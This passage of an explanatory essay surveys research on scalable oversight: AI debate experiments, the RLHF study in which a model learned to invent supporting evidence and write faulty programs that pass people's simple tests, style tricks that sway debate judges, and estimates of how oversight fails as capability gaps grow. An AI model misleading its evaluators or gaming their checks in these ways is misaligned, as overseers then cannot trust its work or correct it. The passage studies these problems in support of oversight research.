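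Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the debaters with AI models in 2024. People who judged these debates were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Judges were also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, which was encouraging because future systems will probably be more persuasive.

These judges weren't much like the hirer. They hadn't read the story but could easily have understood it, and they could see which quotations were genuine. A judge who lacks mathematical training can't make up for it by reading a genuine quotation from a proof. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on tasks where the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

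Later experiments have used topics that people know little about or disagree on. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes debates about COVID-19 before judges who either accepted or doubted the scientific consensus. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic, and at first only 41.3% chose the right answer to the specific question. After the debate, 57.6% did. Consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer,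 made no clear difference.

| Experiment | Who judged | What the judges lacked | Right after a debate | Right in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues (2023) | People | A story | 84% | 74%, with one adviser |
| Khan and colleagues (2024) | People | A story | 88% | 60%, with no help |
| Khan and colleagues (2024) | AI models | A story | 76% | 48%, with no help |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | People | Agreement on the facts about COVID-19 | 70.1% | 60.0%, with one adviser |
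| Carro and colleagues | People | Knowledge of the technology | 57.6% | 48.8%, with one adviser |

Debate helped in every row of the table, but the judges were least accurate in the experiment most like the hirer's position. The judges chose between two answers, so guessing would be right half the time. A verdict that is right 57.6% of the time has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4, roughly the same as an applicant's confident manner in the invented example. The experiments differ in many other ways, including the difficulty of the questions, so the table doesn't prove that lack of knowledge caused the lower scores.

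Carro and colleagues found two things that could help a layperson. Judges who were very confident after a debate were more reliable than the others, and groups of judges with weighted votes improved from 45.8% to 65.3%. They also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily have been chance.

Companies would probably prefer AI judges, because people are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues found that with debate, the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of another, Claude Sonnet 4, fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. Both changes could have been due to chance. In most of their experiments with AI judges, debate brought no gain like the one they had found with people.

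*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a way to test which part of a debate helps judges. Some judges see a full debate, and others see only the proposed answer and a critic's first response to it. If both groups did equally well, the later exchanges would be adding nothing, and a company could save money by asking for a single criticism.

### When the judge is easy to convince

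When a company uses people's verdicts to train an AI system, it changes how reliable those verdicts are. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like those they rated highly. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They asked people to judge a model's answers to reading questions and its solutions to programming problems, giving them three to ten minutes for each.

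After the training, people approved of the model's answers more often, but the answers were no more likely to be right. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 points for the programs. Without being told to mislead anyone, the model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people were likely to run.

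Suppose people approve of 90% of a model's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. They are then 2.25 times as likely to approve of a right answer as a wrong one. If training the model raises the 40% to 64%, this likelihood ratio falls to about 1.4, even though the people are just as intelligent and try just as hard. This supports Wentworth's claim that clients may not notice when delegation fails. The result came from older models and hurried judges, and people with more time or better tools would presumably have caught more mistakes.

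A more persuasive system could make people's approval almost useless as evidence. If it could convince people of 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones, they would be only about 1.06 times as likely to accept a true claim as a false one. Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism would then be justified wherever people judge a proposal by whether it convinces them. Persuasiveness would matter less for formal proofs or measured results, where people don't have to rely on feeling convinced.

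Debate might reduce the danger by giving each persuasive system an equally persuasive opponent, but style can still sway a judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that tricks such as needless jargon moved people's verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them.

### What happens as the gap in ability grows?

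Most of these experiments test one pair of debaters and one kind of judge. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the chance of successful oversight changes as an AI system becomes more capable than its overseer. The overseer was also an AI model, and the two played four games. The study measured the difference in their general ability in Elo points, which are used to rate chess players. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to win about 10 games out of 11.

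The overseers didn't have to bridge this gap in one step. In *nested* oversight, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks a stronger one still. Even so, the estimated rates of success at a gap of 400 points were low:

| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code, which involves hidden weaknesses in programs | 10.0% |
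| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates were lower still when the system under supervision was stronger. Debate did much better than the other games, which is some reason to keep working on it, but a method that fails almost half the time would be a poor basis for trusting a dangerous system. The figures suggest that a method that works on today's models could stop working on much stronger ones. However, they come from a mathematical model fitted to simple games between AI systems, so they don't predict how often a team of human researchers would fail.

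In an experiment, Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of a slightly more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the finished model, which had been through Anthropic's full training. The weaker model had therefore done useful alignment work on a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were very close in ability, at 156 and 158 on a general index, and the audit covered only faults that people already knew to look for.

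Companies may also need to check far more work than people can read. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress on scalable oversight in limited settings, but no documented case of a leading AI company using these methods in production. It also found no research on how human oversight could keep up with the large volumes of code and experiments that automated AI research would produce.
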